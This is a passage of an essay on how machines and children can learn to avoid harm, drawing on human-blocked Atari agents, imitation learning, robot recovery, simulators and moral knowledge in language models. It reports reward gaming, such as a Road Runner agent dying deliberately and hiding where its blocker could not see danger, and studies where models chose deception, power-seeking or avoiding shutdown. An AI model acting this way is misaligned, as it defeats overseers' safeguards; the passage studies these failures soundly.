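Road Runner was harder because the player can die in many ways and the agent could score more by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker worked well for millions of frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, which the blocker did not classify as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training examples, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of that level. A learner that keeps exploring will tend to find harmful actions that its blocker misses, especially if they are rewarded.

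Blocking also took a lot of human time. For Pong, the blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The untrained agent attempted one in every 166 observations, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, which comes to a little over four hours. Collecting the examples would take longer with an agent that attempted catastrophes less often. An agent that had already learned to be careful elsewhere might attempt one in every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days.

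The researchers also tested agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. None of these agents stopped causing catastrophes completely, though in principle they could have learned to after a few. In Pong, even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. Once it stopped causing the catastrophe, it apparently forgot how bad it was and had to cause another to relearn.

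Recent experiments have moved from games to real robots. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, trained a robot arm on three tasks, including pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall. Before the arm began trial and error, they gave it recordings of successes, failures and escapes from near-failure. During training, a model predicted whether the arm would fail within the next few steps, and if so, a separate recovery policy took over. The method cut the number of failures that needed human help by 73.1% on average and improved performance by 11.3%. This is useful for a robot that may break a glass, but the remaining failures, more than a quarter, would be far too many for one that may injure a person.

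In many other robot experiments, a person still stands by to take over. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this limits how long and how widely robots can train, because people get tired, react slowly and cost money. Their system has no human in the loop. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to step in, what correction to make and when to hand back control, while a person remains as a last resort. Nearly a decade after the Atari experiments, researchers are still trying to replace the human supervisor with a program.

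### Whether a blocked attempt is harm

*Trial without Error* argues that without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. This is very close to the knowledge claim, but a blocked attempt does not count as causing harm. In the same experiment, the Pong agent went from attempting a catastrophe in one of every 166 observations to about one in 100,000, although the person and the blocker had stopped every attempt. Even a model-free learner can therefore learn from blocked attempts to avoid a harmful act, without causing harm, as long as someone who recognises the act is there to stop it.

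The blocker is an even clearer case, because it never played the game itself and learned to recognise catastrophic actions only from a person's decisions to stop them. It then blocked every catastrophe by several other Pong agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing them. But in Pong it had to learn only one simple concept, the bottom of the screen, and it did less well in Road Runner, where there are many ways to die.

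It is less clear what the blocked agent learned, since it may have learned only which actions bring penalties. *UniIntervene++* mentions an earlier method in which the robot receives a penalty when a person takes over. The robot can then learn from the interruption even if the person's correction is poor, but the interruption does not show what was wrong.

The Pong agent also kept attempting catastrophes after it had mastered the game, in about one episode in a hundred. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and random choice of actions. Until then, the system avoided catastrophe in large part because the blocker stopped the agent's attempts.

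Blocking works only if the watcher recognises the danger in time. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, whereas a driver may make a crash unavoidable long before it happens. Cohen and his co-authors add that people may avoid some dangerous plans only because they would never think of them. Such a person makes a good mentor, since an agent that follows her will avoid those plans too. But if the agent came up with one itself, the mentor might not see the danger and might let the plan go ahead.

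### The protected child

Children explore under many of the same protections. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that a long childhood lets humans explore freely because adults feed and guard them. Weak limbs, stair gates and watchful adults limit the harm from a toddler's mistakes.

Childhood combines most of the ways around the two-world argument. Bruises heal, so many of a toddler's mistakes are recoverable. Harm also increases gradually, so a child can learn from a light slap what a hard one would do. The people around her act as mentors, and she finds crying unpleasant from birth, which serves as a prior. She is therefore never in the position of the machine with the jar, so the proof gives no reason to think she has to hurt anyone.

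Young animals also learn to fear some dangers without meeting them. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) presents an artificial agent, modelled on this kind of learning, that avoids fatal states it has never experienced. The paper also warns of agents that keep away from everything resembling a remembered danger. A self-driving car that learned to fear other vehicles this way would be useless in traffic, where it has to pass close to them safely. Children, too, have to learn to touch people gently rather than stay away from them.

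Gates and soft corners keep the harm from a child's exploration small, but they mainly protect the child herself, so playmates and siblings still suffer much of the harm that remains. Families accept this because the injuries are usually minor. A company that let its robots learn in a similar way would impose the harm on strangers who had not agreed to it.

Engineers can copy some of a child's protections by giving a robot weak motors, limiting its speed and keeping it behind a fence. But a child's strength grows over many years, which gives her understanding time to grow with it, whereas a company can move a program from a simulator into thousands of cars in a day. Lessons the program learned while it was weak may not apply once it is powerful, because its early, small mistakes may not resemble the large ones it could now make.

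Machines can also be harder to supervise than toddlers. An adult is faster than a toddler and has been one, so she can usually guess what the child will do next. *Trial without Error* notes that humans cannot oversee intrinsically high-speed tasks, and the researchers had to slow down even simple video games. A machine may also be harder to predict because it does things toddlers don't, such as waiting in the corner of the screen to be killed.

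People sometimes learn to control machines that can kill, but they have protection while they learn. A learner driver practises with a licensed driver beside her who can intervene. She has also already spent years watching other people drive, and she knows what happens to a pedestrian hit by a car. The Atari agents started with no comparable knowledge.

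## Demonstrations: learning from good conduct and from staged mistakes

Learner drivers have watched other people drive, nearly always without anyone getting hurt. Machines can learn from similar demonstrations, which are records of someone else performing a task. The learner copies the behaviour or infers rules from it. If demonstrations of good conduct could teach harm avoidance, nobody would have to get hurt in the process. But they leave out the acts that the learner needs to avoid, so it has to learn something from their absence.

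### What absence can show

Suppose drivers would mount the pavement to get round a traffic jam on 5% of journeys if it were allowed. A passenger has made 60 journeys and has never seen anyone do it. If it were allowed, the chance of never seeing it in 60 journeys would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. She can reasonably infer that drivers are not supposed to do it.

Few drivers ever want to reverse along a motorway, so suppose they would do it on only 0.1% of journeys if it were allowed. A learner who watches 60 journeys would then have about a 94% chance of never seeing it, so she learns almost nothing from its absence about whether it is forbidden.

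| How often the act would occur if allowed | Chance of not seeing it in 60 journeys | Journeys needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of journeys | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% of journeys | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% of journeys | 94% | 2,995 |
| One journey in a million | 99.99% | About 3 million |

At two journeys a day, 3 million would take her more than 4,000 years.

The table depends on how tempting an act is, not on how harmful it is. When people refrain from a tempting act, they visibly give something up, and an onlooker can wonder why. Hardly anyone would put bleach in coffee even if it were harmless, because it tastes foul, so the woman making coffee can't have learned that bleach is poisonous by watching other people make coffee. Rare catastrophic acts are the hardest to learn about from good conduct alone.

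The absence of an act from demonstrations also does not reveal why people avoid it. Drivers may stay off the pavement because they might hit someone, because the police would fine them or because kerbs damage tyres. A passenger who has only noticed that they stay off it cannot tell whether driving there is harmful or just breaks a convention, so she would not know what to do if she were driving and a police officer waved her onto a crowded pavement.

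Machines can make the same kind of inference. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2020) gave a program a description of a task and the demonstrator's goal, and the program searched for the prohibitions that would make the demonstrations most likely. They tested it partly on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. In the driving example, a ban on using the pavement makes the 60 journeys about 22 times as likely, compared with only 1.06 times for a ban on reversing along motorways. The program must be given the demonstrator's goal, because without it the program cannot identify which shortcuts the demonstrator passed up.

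A learner also needs a default assumption about acts that nobody has shown or mentioned. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about mice on a farm with four barns. Half heard that the mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and half heard that the mice must not visit them. All of them then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 1.93 among those who had heard permissions and 5.74 among those who had heard prohibitions. People who heard only what was allowed assumed that everything else was forbidden, while those who heard only prohibitions assumed the opposite.

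Children aged four to six leaned the same way. After hearing permissions, 23 of 34 said the green barn was not okay, though this result could be due to chance. After hearing prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay. Other children heard that the mice had to visit the red and yellow barns, and 23 of 33 concluded that the green barn was off limits. Adults were slightly more inclined to think it was allowed.

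Learners' assumptions about acts that no rule mentions affect whether they avoid harm. When parents teach young children moral rules, they mostly say "no" or "don't". A child who learns only from prohibitions will assume that a harmful act nobody has mentioned is allowed, unless she can recognise the harm herself. If she instead treats the good conduct she sees as a list of what is allowed, she will be safer but reluctant to try anything new.

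García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that, like SOOPER, starts with a safe but mediocre policy and returns to it in risky situations. The agent treats a situation as risky when it is too different from any it remembers. It copies the safe policy from an existing controller, then varies its actions slightly to look for improvements. Without any variation, a helicopter flown this way would never crash, but its flying wouldn't improve either. Larger variations lead to more discoveries but also more risk.

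### How far a rule reaches

A learner who has inferred a rule still has to work out whom and what it covers. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed that people do this with the size principle, which may also explain how children learn word meanings. According to this principle, the narrowest hypothesis that fits the evidence is the most probable, other things being equal, and becomes more probable relative to the others with each example that fits them all.

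*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people reason about rules in this way. The participants, 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight, saw an island where two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, lived together. In one example, about a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as breaking a rule. They judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

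Suppose the four rule-breakers belong to a group that makes up 20% of the islanders. If the rule applies only to that group, each example is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times as likely as if it applied to everyone, and four examples are 5⁴ = 625 times as likely. A learner who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would then think there was about a 0.2% chance that the rule applied to everyone. If the group makes up 80% of the islanders, four examples are only 2.4 times as likely, and the chance that the rule applies to everyone is about 29%.

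| Size of the group the rule-breakers came from | Chance that the rule applies to everyone, for an unbiased learner | Adults who applied it to the other group | Children who applied it to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of islanders | 0.2% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% of islanders | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% of islanders | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but adults applied the rule to everyone much more often than an unbiased learner would. In the 20% condition, 66% of the five- and six-year-olds and 38% of the seven- and eight-year-olds also applied it to everyone. Partington and his co-authors suggest that people start with a prior in favour of rules that apply to everyone. However, no single prior fits the adults' answers. Matching them would require starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of a general rule in the 20% condition, but only about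 2 to 1 in the 80% condition. People may also treat four examples as weaker evidence than the modelled learner would.

The scope of a rule can determine who gets hurt. Partington and colleagues mention a report that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A child could infer such a rule without being told it if she saw adults object only when the victim was one of their own. A bias towards general rules would help protect outsiders. The island experiment is only indirect evidence for this, though, because it varied who had to obey the rule, not whom it protected.

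The size principle can also lead learners to infer that a rule covers only what people do, not what they allow. In 2016 research by Nichols and his co-authors, participants saw one example of someone breaking a rule by intentionally causing an outcome. According to Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, that was enough for them to infer that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not letting it happen. By the same reasoning, a learner may conclude that a rule covers intended harm but not side effects. May objects that people often wrong each other through omissions and side effects, such as by not repaying debts or by forgetting birthdays. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message also harms someone without intending to.

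Teachers can correct this by choosing better examples. When Ayars and Nichols first taught people three rules that forbade allowing an outcome as well as causing it, those people were more likely to interpret a new rule in the same way. All the examples were of other people's conduct, so the learners could widen their idea of what is forbidden without doing anything wrong themselves.

### Copying an expert

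A machine can also copy good conduct without inferring any rules. In behavioural cloning, a program learns from recordings to predict what an expert would do in each situation, and then does it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that demonstrations can convey things that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup. According to the survey, the method's main weakness is that the recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator got into. A careful driver stays in her lane, so recordings of her driving do not show what to do when two wheels are on the verge.

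This weakness allows small errors to compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number of mistakes an imperfect copy makes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the copy's error rate in situations the expert gets into, and let T be the number of steps. If the copy recovered from each error immediately, it would make about εT mistakes. If each error leads to more errors, the number can grow with εT².

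For example, suppose a copy has an error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, which take 20 seconds at five steering decisions a second. If it always recovers, it makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average. If it gets every remaining step wrong after its first mistake, about 90% of runs still contain no mistakes, but the others contain about 51 each, which raises the average to 4.9. The theoretical upper limit, εT², is 10. Over 1,000 steps, the copy that recovers makes one mistake on average, while the one that does not makes about 368.

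Later work has shown that the danger depends on the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the copy's shortfall relative to the expert need only grow in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the copy uses a single policy throughout, and the training loss penalises the copy for assigning a low probability to what the expert did. Under these conditions, and without further assumptions about the policies, asking the expert more questions during training does not improve this guarantee.

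In contrast, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied actions that vary smoothly, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They proved that when a learner copies an expert in a simple, smooth way, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the effects of small disturbances naturally die out. This is true of any method that learns only from recordings of the expert, unless the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations or the copy behaves in more complicated ways.

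*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains how the two results fit together. Foster's result requires the copy to match the expert very closely, by a standard it can meet when choosing between a few buttons but not when choosing an exact angle. Compounding errors are therefore most dangerous in physical tasks, where a mistake can also injure someone.

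Experiments with robots support this. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports that plain behavioural cloning, choosing one action at a time, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, averaged over 51 tasks. The best of five refined versions succeeded in 9.8%. Programs that predict several actions at once generally do better, but they do not reliably correct their errors either. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) finds few situations in which such a program's errors clearly shrank, and concludes that developers have to train recovery explicitly.

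### Letting the learner go wrong

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell addressed the problem with a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Their 2011 paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describes the following steps.

1. An expert performs the task, and a program learns to copy the recordings.
2. The program performs the task and gets into situations that the expert would have avoided.
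3. The expert labels each of these situations with the right action.
4. The program trains on everything collected so far, and the process repeats from the second step.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. When the program only copied a human player, recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training, and never after 15. In a Super Mario game, programs that only copied the expert got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings did not show how to get over one from right beside it.

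The program had to make errors before it could learn to correct them, but it did not have to cause harm, so these results support the knowledge claim less than they may seem to. The kart had to drift towards the edge so that the human could show it how to steer back. Falling off did not help with this, because steering has no effect on a kart in mid-air.

A supervisor can therefore stop the run after an error but before it causes harm. *InfraVLA* (2026) uses a variant of DAgger to train a robot to navigate with the help of fixed cameras. When the robot strays too far from the demonstrated path, a supervisor takes over and steers it back, and that correction becomes new training data. In simulation the supervisor is a route-planning program, but with a real robot it would be a person.

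DAgger is less helpful when nobody can undo a mistake. Its guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss is then at most about uεT, where ε is the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into. With the earlier figures, the limit is 0.3 if a wrong action adds no more than 3. If a single wrong action ruins the remaining 100 steps, u is 100 and the limit is 10, no better than for plain copying.

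### Mistakes without victims

Developers can also stage the mistakes. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at the self-driving car company Waymo, found that 30 million examples of good driving were not enough to teach a program to drive by imitation alone. So they altered some recordings to make the car seem to have drifted off course, and added a smooth path back. Some of the altered examples involved collisions or leaving the road. To keep the program from simply copying these, they penalized it whenever its planned path overlapped with another vehicle or left the road. The program then handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car.

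This training required no real crashes, but the designers had to know beforehand that collisions were bad. The program learned to keep one shape on a map from overlapping another. Like the baby who stops biting so it can keep feeding, the program avoids hurting people for a reason other than the harm to them.

Staged mistakes can make up for a shortage of demonstrations. *PGDG* (2026) starts with a single demonstration for a two-armed robot, generates ways to recover from nearby errors, and keeps those that would physically work.

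A learner may copy the bad examples it is shown. Language models trained to write insecure code went on to misbehave in other ways. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which concerns programs that use software tools, keeps the failed action and the resulting error message in the record but trains the program only to produce the recovery that follows. The program can therefore use information about the mistake without learning to repeat it.

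Another approach is to ask a person about accidents that have not happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to do this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A program learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action. It uses these predictions to generate short imaginary episodes for a person to score. It selects episodes that it expects to score very well or very badly, ones whose scores it finds hard to predict, and ones unlike those it has already shown. The program learns from the scores to predict how the person would judge new behaviour, and it acts outside the simulation only after this training.

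Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The contractors provided recordings of safe behaviour in a three-dimensional virtual world and then judged imaginary episodes. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

This is a direct counterexample to the knowledge claim, because the program can learn that an act is harmful before it or anyone else has done it. But the person who scores the episodes must recognise the danger, and the program must be able to depict it. If a program has only processed recordings of safe driving, it may generate a scene in which a car passes through a pedestrian without injuring them, so the person would see no injury to object to.

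### Simulated danger and real roads

Developers can use simulators to test self-driving cars in situations too dangerous to stage in real life. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a program that learned by behavioural cloning to drive in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The paper reports that the simulated car left its lane or the road and steered back, although the recordings it learned from included no such recoveries. This suggests that copying can sometimes teach more than the theory guarantees, but it is only an informal observation.

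The paper proposes measuring recovery by starting a simulated car up to three metres from the centre of its lane and up to 30 degrees off course. To pass, the car would have to return to within half a metre of the centre in five seconds without a collision, and stay there for a second. Developers can easily repeat this test thousands of times in a simulator, but it would be reckless to run it even once on a busy street.

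Developers can also use records of past harm. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's driving program in the place of one of the drivers. The program avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Although people died in the original crashes, testing the program in the same situations harmed no one else.

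Results on real roads are encouraging, though they come from Waymo itself. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) estimated that over 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. Cars that are much safer than human drivers can still hurt people. The comparison does not isolate the effect of simulation, because the cars also use detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and experience from earlier driving with a person on board.

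The worst accidents are hard to study on the road because they are so rare. Americans have roughly one road death for every 100 million miles they drive. A car with the same death rate would have a 57% chance of driving 56.7 million miles without a death, and that chance would fall to 5% only after about 300 million miles. Developers cannot drive that far after every software change, so they have to rely partly on simulation to study rare disasters.

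A simulator's usefulness is limited by what its builders know can go wrong. A simulated pedestrian follows a recording or a set of rules, so it may not do what a real one might, such as turn back for a dropped phone. In the reconstructed crashes, the other people might also have acted differently if the car had. A driving program can also learn to exploit a fault in its simulator, just as the Road Runner agent learned to exploit a gap in its safeguards by waiting in the corner of the screen. Developers can find some of these problems by comparing simulated drives with real ones, but the comparison is least useful for accidents that have never happened.

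### Copying and pretending in childhood

Children need far fewer demonstrations than a driving program to conclude that there is a right way to do something. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, describe an experiment in which three-year-olds saw a stranger take some junk out of a rubbish bag and use a piece of wood to push a broken snail shell forward. The children copied this pointless act and protested when someone else used the objects differently. They did not treat the act as a rule if the adult seemed to have done it by accident.

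Children pick up rules quickly by watching others, but they may pick up bad ones just as fast. They also copy steps that do nothing to achieve a goal, because they assume those steps are part of how people do things. A child will copy a careful adult's gentleness with a baby without knowing why it matters. If she sees her older brother shove people aside, she may think that is the normal way to get past them.

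Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, tested how good and bad examples affected aggression in 72 nursery school children. One group saw an adult punch an inflatable doll and hit it with a mallet. Another saw an adult play quietly and ignore the doll, and a third saw no adult. Children who had watched the attack copied much of it. Those who had watched the quiet adult tended to be less aggressive than those who had seen no adult, mainly when the quiet adult was a man.

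Good conduct can therefore encourage restraint as well as show a child what to do. But the experiment does not show that the children would have hit a person, because an inflatable doll cannot be hurt and the children may have understood that it is meant to be hit.

Bandura later showed children a film of someone attacking the doll and varied what happened to the attacker. Children who saw the attacker punished copied less of the attack, but the difference disappeared when Bandura offered all the children rewards for showing what they had seen. They had all learned how to attack the doll, and the punishment had affected only whether they did it. Showing a harmful act in order to condemn it can therefore also teach it, a risk that demonstrating good conduct avoids.

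Pretend play gives children a kind of simulator. A girl can pretend to poison a doll or kill her brother with a cardboard sword without harming either. This could mislead her if she expected a real sword to be as harmless, but children seem to have some protection against this mistake. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that by the age of three, children object when someone playing a game makes a wrong move, but not when she has said she is doing something else. If children can understand that a game's rules apply only within the game, they can also understand that its violence is harmless only there. But the same separation may stop them from applying useful lessons from play to real life.

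What a child can learn from pretend harm also depends on what the players already know. A doll that drinks pretend bleach falls ill only if somebody decides it should. If a girl's older brother says the doll is dying, she may learn from him, rather than from the doll, that bleach is dangerous.

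## Pretrained priors: learning about harm from text

A girl learns about bleach from her brother, who already knows about it, when he tells her that the doll is dying. A language model learns about bleach in much the same way, from people who wrote down what it does. Its training text includes warning labels, court reports and murder mysteries.

### How prediction teaches about harm

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Suppose a story reads "She stirred weedkiller into his coffee, and by morning he was dead." A model that gave "dead" a probability of 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, while a model that gave it 50% gets 0.7. Training adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty. Over billions of sentences, a model predicts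 better if it represents what weedkiller does to people, who will grieve, and whom the police will want to question.

Text also describes harmful acts that a learner wouldn't see by watching people behave well. A learner who only watches people make coffee won't learn that adding weedkiller is dangerous, because nobody adds it. But people like to write about unusual events, so poisonings, which almost no one witnesses, may appear in thousands of stories and news reports.

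A model can predict text well without any tendency to avoid harm. To continue a poisoner's diary, it has to represent what the poisoner would do next, and training rewards it for getting that right. Pretraining could therefore refute the knowledge claim for machines without bearing on the motivation claim.

### Moral knowledge before moral training

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for moral knowledge in BERT, an early language model trained mainly on books and Wikipedia. BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and calculated the direction in which the resulting points differed most. This direction ran roughly from things people think they should do to things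 they think they shouldn't, with "kill people" at the bad end. Positions along it correlated strongly with people's answers to such questions, although nobody had trained BERT to make moral judgements.

The direction accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between the questions, and it might partly separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Schramowski and colleagues did not think they had shown that BERT understands morality. They also warned that its judgements reflect the views of whoever wrote its training text.

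Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, set a harder test, in which a model had to predict whether people would think it acceptable to break a rule in each of 148 cases. Most people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the queue in a shop, but hardly anyone would let a traveller skip an airport queue when the flight leaves in three hours. Some cases involved an invented rule against jumping into a summer camp's pool with a big splash. In one version, the camp made the rule to protect artwork beside the pool, and in another to keep the noise down. A girl who splashes a lot but makes no noise defeats the rule's purpose in the first version but not in the second.

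These cases were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training text. Predictions improved when a model worked through a series of questions about matters such as the rule's purpose and who would be better or worse off. This method beat the best of seven existing models by 6.2 points on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed exceptions and false ones. The model seems to have had some relevant knowledge that it used only when the questions prompted it to.

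More recently, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal patterns of seven pretrained models and the fine-tuned version of each. The researchers gave the models short scenarios about five moral themes, including fairness and care, which covers harm to others. As a control, they used breaches of social convention, an idea from Turiel's theory. They then tested whether the patterns that distinguished these scenarios also distinguished Reddit posts that people had sorted by moral theme.

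All seven pretrained models separated all five themes from mere convention, so predicting text had given them at least a rough version of the distinction that children draw at three or four. Fine-tuning made some of the patterns behind this separation clearer and others less clear, but it did not create them. The separation was sometimes slight, even at the layer of the network that showed it best. Still, strengthening or weakening a pattern shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 combinations of model and theme.

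A model can have these concepts and still weigh them differently from people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 fine-tuned models dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. On the plain versions, 19 of the 22 models mostly kept to the rules. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned the victims into relatives. Each change typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

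Such a shift is not necessarily a mistake, because the 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas shifted too. But people shifted most when the victims were relatives, by 12 points, and least when the description spelled out the benefits, by 8 points, while the benefits had the largest effect on most models. The models may have learned from text which considerations people mention without learning how much each one counts. The models' agreement with people on the plain dilemmas also did not predict whether the same changes would sway them.

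### A language model as another agent's conscience

Moral knowledge from text can restrain a learner that has none of its own. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), by Hendrycks and colleagues, tested this in 25 text adventure games, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. The games reward players for solving puzzles, whether or not they rob or kill anyone along the way. To measure harm, a group of students learned the games' old programming language, then spent six months reading the code and marking every line where something morally important could happen. Each mark recorded whether the event was good or bad, how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3, and whether it concerned the player or the surrounding world.

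A reinforcement learning agent played the games while a separate language model checked the actions it was considering. When the language model rated an action as wrong, the program lowered the value the agent assigned to it, so the agent usually chose something else. Agents with this check behaved less harmfully and still scored about as well as agents without it.

The blocker in the Atari experiments had to learn from about 120 attempted catastrophes in Pong alone, whereas the artificial conscience needed none from the games it supervised because it already had a prior about theft and murder. That prior came only partly from pretraining, because the model had also been trained on people's judgements of everyday situations. The unchanged score is weak evidence about harder tasks, because agents of the time completed only a small part of these games.

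Schramowski and colleagues similarly used the moral direction in BERT to keep another model, GPT-2, from producing abusive text. In both cases, the moral knowledge came from a separate program from the one that acted. Today's AI agents are usually language models themselves, so the same network supplies both the moral knowledge and the action. This removes the need for a separate source of moral judgment only if the network's moral knowledge affects its actions.

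### Whether a learner has to read about harm

Developers commonly filter abusive text out of pretraining data so that models will not imitate it. But if models learn about harm by reading, this filtering could also limit what they learn about it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using small models with about a billion parameters. They trained some only on cleaned web text and others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, with the 4chan share ranging up to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the toxicity of what the models wrote from 0 to 100. One method, called steering, shifts a model's internal activity away from the pattern for toxic text as the model writes.

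| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred over rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had trained on 4chan was worse at first but better after every treatment. The researchers think that when a model rarely encounters abuse, its internal pattern for abuse overlaps with patterns for unrelated things, so suppressing it disturbs them too. They think more examples make the pattern more distinct and easier to suppress. Consistent with this, simple classifiers could recognise toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan posts.

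The benefit was under two points for fine-tuning on example answers and about 20 for weak steering, which barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but raised the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text from the equivalent of about 14 equally likely options to about 25. Too much abusive text also reduced the benefit, and the best share for steering was around 10%. The scores measure only abusive language, so polite instructions for poisoning someone would score well.

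Developers can also keep harmful material but change how the model encounters it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores web text for safety, rewrites harmful passages to put them in context, and adds examples of refusals and lessons in moral reasoning. It also tags harmful passages during pretraining so that developers can later steer the model away from writing similar text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI affects how models act when they play the part of an AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI and stories about sinister machines, about 9% of the text. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either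 badly or well in difficult situations.

The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in thousands of imaginary situations. The wrong choice usually meant deceiving people, gaining power or avoiding being switched off. They had written the extra documents about situations in only some of the questions, so they could use the rest to test whether the models applied what they had learned to other situations.

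| Pretraining text | Wrong choices, situations in the added documents | Wrong choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column is better evidence, because each situation in the other column had inspired thousands of the added documents. On the separate questions in the last column, adding bad examples made no difference, but adding good examples reduced wrong choices from 40% to 6%. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both gave about the same results as adding good examples alone.

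Removing bad material helped in one study and adding it helped in the other, but in both, more bad material made a model behave worse before any further training. The results after further training also partly agree. Once Tice and colleagues had fine-tuned all their models in the same way, the one trained with extra stories of bad AIs made fewer wrong choices than the one trained on ordinary text. A model may be easier to correct if it has already formed a clear representation of what it should avoid. But when the researchers added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the damage remained after fine-tuning. Early exposure followed by correction may therefore be useful, but late exposure is riskier.

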